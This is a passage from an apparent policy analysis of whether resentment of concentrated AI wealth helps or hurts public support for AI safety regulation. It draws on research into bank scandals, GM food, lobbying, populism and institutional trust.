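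The difference of 0.02 between them is small, about a tenth of the typical spread among respondents. The direction also depends on the method of calculation. When Pitlik and Kouba estimated the two kinds of trust separately, a full point less trust in companies added 0.093 to support for intervention, while a full point less trust in the state removed only 0.022, an effect they could barely distinguish from zero. Suppose a scandal lowers Maria's trust in both by 0.1. The gap between them stays the same, so the calculation based on the gap predicts no change in her support, but the separate estimates predict a rise of 0.007. Trust in the state would have to fall more than four times as far as trust in companies to cancel the effect.

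These figures support the optimists' case, but they measure attitudes to the economy in general. Someone can want the state to own the railways without trusting officials to decide whether an AI model is safe.

### Bank scandals and financial rules

Banks offer a closer test, because financial regulation is technical, few people follow it and the firms involved are rich and unpopular. *Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2020, and later ran experiments on those who stayed in the panel. Each participant read one news article. Some read about a real bank scandal, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers, while the control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company. Everyone then responded to six statements about financial regulation, for example that bankers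 whose excessive risks endanger jobs and the economy should face jail.

Across the six countries, every version of the scandal story raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, or 13% to 17% of the typical spread in people's answers. One version, which described how banks had captured their regulators, with staff moving between the two, raised support by 0.12. So reading about a compromised regulator did not reduce support for regulation, at least when the same article gave readers a bank to be angry with. Anger accounted for part of the effect, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

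The effect is modest and uneven. When Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test with different scandals, the effect fell to 0.06, and they found no clear effect in Germany or the United States, although they had found one in both countries the first time. They found none in Switzerland either time, perhaps because the Swiss trust their banks more. The articles described misconduct and did not vary how rich the banks or their owners were, so the experiment does not show whether enormous profits without a scandal would have the same effect.

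Culpepper expects a scandal involving AI. He told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that it could be a safety failure or a financial crash, and that afterwards "you can bet you're going to get big AI regulation". His main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Republican senators were blocking it, but they gave way within days after Senator Carl Levin published emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged an investment they were selling to clients. Congress loosened the law in 2018, however, and Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks it had released from some requirements, collapsed in 2023.

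Some scandals produced no national law. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning American outlets mostly blamed weak regulation and right-leaning ones blamed its founder's morals, and their audiences drew different lessons. In another of the pair's experiments, participants read that Exxon's scientists had accurately forecast global warming decades ago. Readers in Britain, France and Germany wanted more climate regulation, as did American Democrats, but American Republicans did not. Culpepper is hopeful about AI because majorities of both parties' voters already want it regulated. That could change if the parties explain the first AI disaster differently.

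### Genetically modified food and missing benefits

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) food shows that a technology can lose public support without a scandal over fraud. Scientific assessments found no special risk, so industry and regulators assumed that people misunderstood the danger and needed better information. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, tested that assumption with a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They grouped respondents by their views on whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations.

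| View of GM food | Share of sample | Attitude to developing it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% in favour |
| Benefits, no risks | 14% | 81% in favour |
| Risks, no benefits | 62% | 83% opposed |
| Neither | 6% | Not analysed |

About half of those who saw a risk were willing to accept it if they also saw a benefit. Most Europeans saw no benefit, and in group discussions people asked why anyone should take a chance on new food when the shops were already full of good food. Gaskell suggested in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* that a lack of benefits may even make a technology look more dangerous. Participants in the discussions were much more favourable towards medical uses of the same science.

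If AI's gains go to a few firms, more people may see AI the way opponents of GM food saw that technology, as a risk taken for somebody else's profit. Safety rules would then be popular even among people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, because the rules would take away nothing they value. But the survey asked about benefits to "many people", so it doesn't isolate resentment of the companies that profited. AI also differs from GM food because hundreds of millions of people choose to use it. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work can resent its maker and still oppose a rule that would take the chatbot away.

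### Would angry voters choose a ban?

The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, despite the reassuring assessments. People who want AI tested and supervised worry about this kind of outcome. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to data centre construction, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the safety movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy answers that Congress will act anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does.

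The model in *Regulation and Distrust* gives Leicht's fear some support. In it, honest officials ban everything because they can't tell good businesses from bad ones. By the same reasoning, it is sensible to want a ban on advanced AI if nobody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, or if voters don't believe the people who claim they can. Distrust may also push some people the other way. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019), a study of up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies, found that those who trust strangers hold more moderate views on government intervention. So as trust falls, a ban and no rules at all could both gain supporters at the expense of careful oversight.

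But angry voters rarely write laws themselves. Culpepper and Lee say that outrage creates an opportunity to pass new laws, and that what passes depends on who has spent years preparing a proposal. In California a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected signatures for a privacy measure, and public anger over a Facebook data scandal in 2018 made it so likely to win that legislators passed a privacy law of their own, which they could amend later. Technology companies then tried to weaken that law. In 2020 Mactaggart returned with a ballot measure more than 50 pages long, which guarded against lobbying by allowing later amendments only if they strengthened it. About 56% of voters approved it.

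California instead moved from a strict bill to a milder law. Tran describes how Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans and independent audits and made developers liable for harm, then convened experts whose advice shaped the lighter SB 53. Safety advocates got a workable law without compulsory audits. Congress already has both kinds of proposal in the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, and the ban on superintelligent AI that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. After a serious accident, angry voters could support either.

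## The argument that rival demands and lobbying money matter more than distrust

Safety rules could fail even if resentment of AI fortunes didn't change anyone's opinion of the rules or trust in regulators. Voters have limited attention, and angry voters may focus on jobs, electricity bills or taxes instead. AI companies have money to spend on lobbying and elections, and legislators may listen to them more than to a public that wants stricter rules but rarely votes based on the issue.

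### When jobs take over the debate

In early 2025, soon after OpenAI released an AI agent that could do some junior research work, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that employment would come to dominate AI policy. People notice job losses, both among their friends and in the unemployment figures, and they vote on them. Political parties also have long experience of promising to protect jobs but no familiar response to the risk of losing control of AI. When the White House launched Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, executives promised great changes to science and productivity, but reporters kept asking about unemployment. Leicht expects any proposal with no obvious connection to jobs to lose headlines and sponsors.

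Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, thinks many older causes are absorbing AI. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun (2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it care little whether chatbots are useful, because they object to billionaires forcing an unwanted change on everyone else. Politicians can also use AI to justify plans they already had. Sun writes that AI gives Sanders a new reason for public health insurance and a tax on billionaires, and gives the Pentagon a reason to control private companies. In *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, Precariat Musings objects that most people aren't forming a worldview about AI at all. If that is right, their anger is even less likely to focus on a particular AI rule.

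Concentrated gains help explain why the demands drift away from safety. Sun told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in the industry believe anyone without shares in a leading AI company will lose all economic leverage. Someone who believes this and owns no shares has a reason to want a tax, a public stake or a job guarantee, whereas an audit for biological weapons risk would not protect their economic leverage.

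A bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in March 2026 shows how this can happen. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passed laws that made AI safe, shared its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe". Sanders talked at length about extinction when announcing it, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concludes that safety is "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. A deal on taxes and electricity might satisfy most of that coalition even if Congress left out testing.

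The eleven-country survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli report supports the claim about jobs, but not the claim that concentrated gains anger people. Support for strict regulation of workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. If people mainly resented profits, they should have been strictest about layoffs that made companies richer. The survey dates from spring 2024, before most people had heard of trillion-dollar AI companies, and it covered AI at work, so it can't show how the same people would rank a safety rule against a jobs programme.

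### The case against a popular movement

Since safety advocates can't avoid these grievances, some want to recruit the people who hold them. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that this would hand control of the cause to others. Complicated arguments about misuse and loss of control have not drawn crowds, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and inequality. This would attract people who care most about those issues, and the movement's demands would come to reflect their priorities.

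Leicht gives two reasons why safety advocates would struggle to keep such a movement on course. First, the useful demands change as the technology does. A campaign formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Second, AI safety has no public measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling, so leaders who propose a new demand can't easily show their followers why the old one no longer serves the goal.

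Leicht also worries that visible ties to safety funding could weaken the support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and he thinks they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. If industry lobbyists could have traced the phone calls to groups with safety funding, senators might have dismissed the calls. He prefers narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

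*Seductive Salience* (April 2026) extends Leicht's argument from movements to public attention in general. Leicht (2026) expects that once voters care strongly about an AI issue, policy will depend more on the economy and the parties' existing quarrels than on evidence about AI. He therefore thinks advocates should seek publicity for measures that can't pass without it, such as large-scale redistribution, and avoid it for measures that need precision. He includes frontier safety rules in the second group because a clumsy rule could do harm, for example by leading companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. He admits that delaying the public's say raises a democratic problem, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a solution first and that voters can judge the result.

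### Replies from those who want mass support

Hashim accepts that safety is the weaker partner but doubts that quiet negotiation can do better. He calls it "optimistic, if not naive" to expect experts to win strong rules by themselves in current American politics. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of the campaign group Sapiens First, makes the related point that populism is coming whether or not safety advocates take part. Leicht's worry that other causes would push safety out of a broad coalition is less troubling if safety would otherwise have no coalition.

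McCoy and Tran both treat resentment of concentrated power as common ground between safety and the other causes. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point and recommends meeting people in unions, churches and town halls. A former campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, goes further in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*. Writing under the pseudonym themayadecline (2026), the manager argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits. On this account, safety is a fight against corporate power, which the left has long experience with, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally once serious limits are under consideration.

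The climate movement offers some encouragement, because it linked visible harms such as traffic pollution to a long-term global danger, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes. But burning less petrol cuts both local pollution and carbon dioxide, so climate campaigners could offer one remedy for both problems. Protecting jobs and testing models for dangerous abilities are separate measures, and only slowing AI down would address both concerns. That may be why broad AI coalitions keep settling on a pause in AI development.

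An alliance with the left also loses votes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* observes that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing, and urges advocates to find supporters in both parties and give each side its own reason to care. This is a serious objection to the strategy of Mamdani's former manager, because the existing safety coalition includes Republicans such as Hawley and Obernolte.

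One experiment suggests that politicised grievance may produce less of a takeover than Leicht fears and less of a movement than his critics want. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) presented competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The arguments shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to sign real petitions on Change.org and lowered support for the most extreme petitions. Signing an online petition is a small step, though, and people who have just lost a job may behave differently.

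Sun wants a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears about AI and redistributes some of the gains, though she admits that she doesn't yet know what it would contain. If voters could settle the economic dispute, they might consider technical rules more calmly.

### Why a few companies can outspend millions of voters

Public support may also matter less than either side of that dispute assumes. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. When a law benefits everyone in a group, each member gains whether or not they helped to win it. A member therefore has a financial reason to fund a campaign only if their share of the expected gain exceeds its cost, that is, if *s* × *p* × *V* > *C*, where *s* is the member's share, *V* is the group's total stake, *p* is how much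 the campaign raises the chance of success, and *C* is its cost.

Suppose a safety rule would cost four AI companies $1 billion each and be worth an average of $40 to each of 260 million American adults, or $10.4 billion in total. The country would gain from passing it. Now suppose a $100 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Each company would save an expected $200 million, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. If voters could restore those 20 points with their own $100 million campaign, they would gain about $2 billion in total. But a voter who gave $20 would raise the rule's chance of passing by 0.000004 percentage points, which is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to that voter.

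Concentration matters here separately from the size of the industry. If forty companies shared the same $4 billion loss equally, each would expect to save only $20 million from the campaign. None would pay for it alone, so they would have to organise, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. This problem largely disappears when the gains from AI go to a few firms. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026.

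Companies can use this money to influence elections without changing anyone's mind about safety. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on behalf of a New York legislator running for Congress, the committee Leading the Future opposed Bores because he supports AI safety, but left the subject out of its advertisements because its own position was so unpopular. This claim comes from a supporter, but the tactic makes sense, since a committee can use whichever complaint will lose the candidate the most votes.

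Large groups sometimes win. Olson noted that they can organise by offering members something that non-members don't get, as trade unions and professional associations do. A few rich donors can also pay on everyone's behalf. Leicht argues that AI policy differs from the old contests between poor campaigners and tobacco companies, because the organisations that want regulation are well funded. AI companies also do not always share an interest, as OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law shows.

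Public attention can also overcome money. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that business usually gets the corporate rules it wants while voters ignore them, but loses that advantage once they pay attention. This is awkward for Leicht, because lobbyists do best in the same quiet setting that he thinks allows careful drafting. Leicht replies that fear of future public anger can make companies compromise now. A company that blocks every moderate rule may gain a few months without regulation and then face a much harsher law. That depends on companies believing that the anger will come and that they can't buy their way out of it.

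### Does policy follow the rich?

The best-known evidence that money outweighs public opinion is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used surveys about 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median and the 90th percentile of income, recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

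The opinions of middle-income citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page considered them separately. When they considered all three together, the affluent and interest groups still had influence, but middle-income citizens had almost none. Changes that one in five affluent people favoured happened about 18% of the time, while changes that four in five favoured happened about 45% of the time. In a later reply to critics, which Election Law Blog excerpted, Gilens and Page repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over government.

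Critics first questioned how often the groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes their finding that the rich and middle-income people agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win only a little more often when the two groups disagree. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test could greatly understate the influence of middle-income people.

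The newest criticism concerns the way Gilens separated the groups in the work that led up to the 2014 paper. Because rich and poor usually agree, he looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within separate groups vanishes when someone combines them. These invented figures show how:

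| Type of proposal | Support among poorer people | Support among affluent people | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Affluent people favor proposals A and B more than C and D. Within each pair, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points as poorer people's support rises by 30. Averaging across all four hides this and makes poorer people's opinions seem irrelevant, because the proposals that 20%, 50% and 80% of poorer people support all have an average chance of 30%. Enns found a similar pattern in Gilens's real data and concluded that the data don't show that policy ignores ordinary people.

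However, the invented figures also fit a Congress that listens only to the affluent, where a proposal's chance of becoming law rises by 10 points for every 30 points of affluent support, whatever poorer people think. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related doubt with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Gelman asked whether the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals still have a better chance when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replied that legislators couldn't be tracking the gap between income groups, so something else must explain the pattern. Enns also says that Gilens's data can't settle which income group has more influence, but found that policy does follow the opinion of the public as a whole, even after allowing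 for the positions of business and other interest groups.

None of this research measures the opinions of the people who own AI companies. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes two Californian schoolteachers could earn together. *Affluent Authoritarianism*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, defends the original research partly by treating opinion in the top tenth as a stand-in for opinion in the top 1% or 2%, while Enns presents evidence that it can't stand in for the views of the super-rich. For AI, the findings on organised groups are more useful than the comparison between income groups, and suggest that lobbying and public opinion both matter.

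Gilens and Page also found that changes are hard to pass no matter who wants them. Even when about four in five Americans favoured a change, it happened less than half the time. This helps AI companies when they want Congress to leave them alone, since they only have to block a bill, but hinders them when they want Congress to override state laws, since they then have to pass one.

The public can therefore want rules for years without getting them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites British polling in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 84% worried that the government cared more about the technology industry than about keeping people safe. Many people must hold both opinions, but public support has not yet led to such a regulator.

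### What each view predicts

The two views in this section and the two before it lead to different expectations about what should happen as AI fortunes grow:

| View | Public trust | Poll support for safety rules | Content of bills | Campaign spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust weakens support | Falls for regulators and safety scientists as well as companies | Falls, most among people who lose trust | Legislators drop rules that rely on expert judgement | Attacks on experts and regulators win votes |
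| Resentment strengthens support | Falls further for companies than for regulators | Rises | Audits, penalties and powers to stop releases get tougher | Industry money backfires on the candidates it helps |
| Grievance changes the subject | May not change | Stays high, but few voters treat the rules as a priority | Jobs, data centres, children and taxes crowd out testing | Advertisements on all sides concentrate on those subjects |
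| Money buys influence | May not change | Stays high | Binding rules stall or lose their audits and penalties | Industry money defeats supporters of safety rules, often on unrelated issues |

Polls can help distinguish the first two views from each other and from the rest, but high support without new laws would fit both of the others. The fate of other AI bills is a better way to tell those two apart. If rival demands are crowding out safety, we should see Congress passing AI laws to meet those demands, including some that cost the companies money. If lobbying is the main obstacle, those bills should stall as well, because limits on layoffs or on chatbots in schools also reduce profits. Rival demands and lobbying could also work together, since a company might gladly pay for a jobs fund in return for weaker audits.

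## Does economic unfairness lower trust in regulators and experts?

Unequal gains from AI can weaken support for safety rules through distrust only if people who feel cheated lose faith in regulators and scientists as well as in the companies. AI fortunes are too recent for long-term studies of this, but economists and political scientists have studied how voters reacted to recessions, foreign competition and industrial robots. Much of their work measures votes for populist parties, which tend to attack experts along with politicians. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, said on an American Economic Association podcast that populists rank the people's common sense above the ideas of officials, judges and scientists.

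### Economic shocks and populist votes

*The populist backlash against globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that economic insecurity causes populism. It includes only studies designed to separate cause from coincidence, 36 in total, for example by comparing regions that foreign competition had hit to different degrees. All 36 reported that insecurity raised support for populists, and a recurring estimate was that it explained about a third of recent surges in populism. Of their 144 separate estimates, 96 showed a clear rise in populism, 41 no clear effect and 7 a clear fall.

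Researchers and journals prefer striking results, so published studies as a group can exaggerate an effect. Small studies give erratic estimates, and if only the impressive ones reach print, small studies will show larger effects on average than big ones. Scheiring and colleagues tested for this by fitting a line to all the estimates:

effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If *b* is above zero, the less precise estimates are larger, which suggests publication bias. The other term, *a*, is the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. Scheiring and colleagues found that *b* was above zero. The average effect was 0.058 on a scale from −1 to 1, but *a* was only 0.016, which was still distinguishable from zero. That scale can't be converted directly into votes, but the estimate of a third is probably too high.

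Stats and Society's *Does economic hardship really explain populism* rereads the same estimates sceptically, noting that import competition raised populism in only 28 of 47 and job insecurity in only 24 of 42. Cuts in public spending and people's own sense of hardship had more consistent effects. The post treats people's sense of hardship as weak support for the economic explanation, because people often misjudge the economy and take their impressions from the news or their party. That objection matters less for AI, because a voter who wrongly believes that AI fortunes came at her expense may resent them as much as one who is right.

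In *Economic causes of populism*, Margalit thinks economists overstate those causes. He separates a factor's power to tip an election from its power to explain why so many people voted as they did. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, for example, competition from Chinese imports shifted the vote by about 4 percentage points, enough to decide the result, according to Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism*. But 52% voted to leave, so about 48% would have done so anyway. The same essay cites a study of 25 countries in which economic insecurity accounted for about 7.4% of the populist vote, even with its indirect effects included.

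These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some measure insecurity's share of a populist party's growth and others its share of the party's total vote. If a party grows from 10% of the vote to 25%, and insecurity explains a third of the growth, insecurity accounts for 5 points, or a fifth of the party's total vote. For safety rules, the effect on changes in support may matter more, at least where a rule has only a narrow majority that a small shift could overturn.

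The essay also reports that economically insecure people typically make up only 15% to 35% of the supporters of right-wing populist parties in ten European countries. But this method counts only people who are badly off themselves, and people with secure jobs may also react to hardship among their neighbours. *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements* (Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier, 2024) describes German evidence that people at every income level in economically disadvantaged regions lose trust in the political system and the established parties.

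Voters can also change their behaviour without changing their opinions much. Walter (2021), in *The Backlash Against Globalization*, compared answers to the same questions in 15 countries in 1995, 2003 and 2013, and found no large swing against trade, immigration or international organisations. Votes for parties that opposed them still rose, because those parties drew attention to these issues and gave existing sceptics someone to vote for. A party could do the same with AI regulators. The minority that distrusts the testers might then gain influence in legislatures even while polls showed steady support for testing.

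### Robots and the radical right

Research on robots is the closest of this work to AI. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They couldn't simply ask people what job they had, because automation might already have pushed them out of a better one. A man who would once have welded cars may now drive a delivery van, and his current job would make him look untouched by robots. They built a measure of exposure from three parts instead:

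1. The chance that someone with the person's characteristics, such as age and education, would have worked in each occupation before automation.
2. How easily machines could do the work of each occupation.
3. How fast the person's country was installing robots that year.

Suppose the only occupations are factory work, with an automation score of 0.8, and shop work, with a score of 0.2. Someone with a 30% chance of doing factory work scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, while someone with a 5% chance scores 0.23. Multiplying each score by the national pace of robot adoption in a given year gives the person's exposure for that year.

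People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. Stanig told PsyPost that the reaction probably went to the right partly because trade unions had declined, which suggests the same grievance could have moved people to the left if someone had organised it that way.

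Colantone saw one hopeful difference between robots and foreign competition. He told Bocconi University that firms that install robots tend to be successful, so in principle they create money for redistribution. AI companies create far more. But the study measures what workers stood to lose, so it can't show whether they would have been less angry if the robots' owners had gained less. Scheiring and colleagues' 36 studies have the same limit. The causes they examine include import competition, automation, spending cuts, bank failures and foreign-currency debt, but not the growth of a few people's fortunes.

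### From votes to trust

A populist vote is only a rough sign of distrust. In the ten European countries covered by *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, the correlation between voting for a populist party and trusting "the system and the elite" was −0.25, so each accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an early version of the robot study, measured attitudes a little closer to trust. It found that people with higher exposure to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

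The best direct evidence comes from *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017). Unemployment in the EU rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, but it rose much more in some regions than in others. The paper uses this variation to compare each region with itself over time, drawing on surveys from 184 regions in 24 countries between 2000 and 2014. Permanent differences between regions, such as a long history of corruption, therefore can't explain its results.

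The table shows the change in trust associated with a 5-percentage-point rise in unemployment. The estimates in the right-hand column include separate trends for northern, southern, eastern and central Europe, so they mostly compare regions within the same part of the continent. "Unclear" marks estimates that Algan and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero.

| Trust in | Common trend for Europe | Separate trends for each part of Europe |
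|---|---|---|
| National parliament | −3.4 points | −1.5 points |
| Politicians | −2.9 points | −1.5 points |
| Legal system | −2.2 points | Unclear (−0.6) |
| European Parliament | −1.7 points | Unclear (−0.3) |
| Police | Unclear (−0.2) | Unclear (+0.6) |
| United Nations | Unclear (−0.1) | Unclear (+0.2) |

A region might lose both jobs and trust because of some third change. Algan and colleagues therefore isolated the part of the rise in unemployment that came from a region's dependence on construction before the crisis. Building had boomed and then collapsed, so regions with many builders lost more jobs for reasons that had little to do with their politics. The results were similar. The method assumes that construction affects politics only through unemployment. Algan and colleagues couldn't prove this, but they checked corruption, education and immigration and found no sign that these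 explained the pattern.

People who lost trust in the politicians they could blame for the crisis did not lose trust in the police, who had nothing to do with it, or in the United Nations. Voters who lose their jobs to AI might likewise keep trusting an AI safety regulator, unless it had approved the model that replaced them or its leaders were visibly close to the companies.

The effects were also small. By these estimates, a 4-point rise in unemployment, the average increase in the EU, lowers trust in parliament by 1.2 to 2.7 points. If each point meant that 1% of voters lost trust, and one in five of them also turned against a safety rule, support for the rule would fall by about half a point at most. Unemployment rose much more in Greece and Spain, where it passed 20%, and job losses on the scale Amodei predicts would be closer to what those countries experienced.

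Other researchers largely agree on this step. *When Trust Becomes a Luxury* (Jansen, 2023) reviews evidence that deep and visible downturns reduce people's confidence that institutions can and will do their job. Margalit accepts that hard times make elites look less competent and so increase distrust, although he treats the financial crisis as a trigger of populism and not its root cause. In a VoxEU summary, Algan and colleagues argued that governments can't carry out painful reforms unless voters expect the gains to "be shared broadly rather than captured by selfish economic and political elites". This is close to the worry about AI, but it goes further than their data, which covered unemployment and not how people thought the gains were shared.

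### Insecurity, inequality and unfairness

Economic insecurity is the risk of losing income. Inequality is the size of the economic gap between people, and unfairness is a judgement about how that gap arose. AI could widen the gap without anyone losing a job, and people could still think the result is fair.

Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom (2017), in *Why people prefer unequal societies*, argued that unfairness bothers people, rather than inequality itself. Part of their evidence came from experiments in which children divided erasers between two boys who had tidied a room. When the number of erasers was odd, most children threw one away rather than give one boy more. When the experimenter mentioned that one boy had done more work, the children gave him the extra eraser. Adults accept inequality too. Americans asked to describe their ideal distribution of wealth gave the richest fifth more than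 three times as much as the poorest fifth.

Many people admire successful inventors, which could reassure AI executives, but the public case against AI fortunes is already mostly about unfairness. Sanders's complaint about the unpaid use of other people's work, for example, could apply to a modest fortune too.

Eric Protzer and Paul Summerville applied a similar idea to politics in their 2022 book *Reclaiming Populism*. They argue that people turn to populists when they don't get the opportunities they think they deserve. Protzer compared places within and across rich countries and found that populism was stronger where social mobility was low, meaning that children's incomes depended heavily on their parents'. Populism was not consistently related to income or wealth inequality. If Protzer and Summerville are right, the fall in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson,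 Chandar and Chen reported may do more to increase support for populists than Anthropic's valuation. However, places with low mobility differ from others in many ways, and comparing them at one moment can't show which difference explains the populism.

Dorn and colleagues give inequality more weight, listing a widening gap between rich and poor among the most important causes of populism and lost trust. The studies they review differ in their findings. One links inequality in Europe to support for left-wing parties, and another links growing gaps between German regions to support for the radical right. A third finds that people who grew up in times of high inequality were less likely to support redistribution, perhaps because they saw large gaps as normal. Extreme AI fortunes might likewise provoke less anger in people who grow up with them.

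How people explain a loss also affects what they ask for. In experiments by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, which Dorn and colleagues describe, readers who learned that bad management had caused job losses wanted better social security, while those who learned that a company had moved the jobs abroad wanted protection from trade. By analogy, people may support quite different laws depending on whether they blame AI job losses on greedy executives, careless regulators or unstoppable technology.

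### Inequality and conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy beliefs are a more extreme form of distrust. Someone who thinks that officials and scientists secretly work for the rich has no reason to believe a safety evaluation. *The impact of economic inequality on conspiracy beliefs* (Salvador Casara, Suitner and Jetten, 2022) reported that people in more unequal countries were more likely to hold such beliefs. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs* summarises the paper's experiments, in which participants who imagined a society with wide income gaps endorsed conspiracy theories more than those who imagined one with narrow gaps. According to *Conspiracy Mentality*, a feeling that society was breaking down accounted for the link.

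Salvador Casara and colleagues also found that conspiracy beliefs were associated with greater willingness to take collective action against inequality. So the same suspicion that could undermine a regulator could also lead people to demand restraints on the rich.

Newer experiments cast doubt on how easily unfairness produces such beliefs. *Emotional pathways linking relative deprivation experiences to conspiracy beliefs* (Abad Borger and Walther, 2026) combined eight studies with 3,306 participants. Each person played a game for real money against a supposed partner, and in the unfair version the partner kept winning much more for no good reason. Participants then answered questions about conspiracies, including, in some studies, one about distrust of experts. The unfair game reliably made people angry and disgusted, and angrier people believed more in conspiracies. But the unfair game's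 overall effect on conspiracy beliefs was very small, and its direction varied from study to study.

Losing a few coins to a stranger is a mild injustice, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from years of watching others get rich. It does suggest that people can get angrier without becoming more distrustful. The finding that angrier people were more conspiratorial may not mean that anger causes conspiracy beliefs, because Abad Borger and Walther manipulated only the game, not people's anger, and people prone to conspiracy beliefs may get angry more easily.

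*Perceptions of anomie in society shape support for wealth redistribution* (Kirkland, Klebl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans and Britons and found that those who saw more decay in society wanted drastic change, which raised their support for redistributing wealth. But they also expected the government to mismanage the money, which lowered their support. The optimists and pessimists disagree about which of these reactions would shape support for AI safety rules, but in this study the same people had both.

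### Do scientists and regulators lose trust along with politicians?

People in rich countries trust some institutions more than others, in a fairly stable order. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed about 60,000 people in 30 countries in 2023 and found that 63% trusted the police, 54% the courts, 45% the national civil service, 39% the national government and 24% political parties. An AI regulator would be part of the civil service, so it would probably start with less trust than a court but more than the politicians who created it.

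In the same survey, only about 30% thought it likely that their government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry but could harm society. Trust in national government was about 17 points lower among people with financial worries than among those without them. It was 47 points lower among people who felt they had no say in what the government does than among those who felt they did. Part of the 47-point gap must exist because people who already trust the government are more likely to feel that it hears them. Even so, this rough comparison fits the idea that procedural fairness affects trust in institutions more than distributive fairness does.

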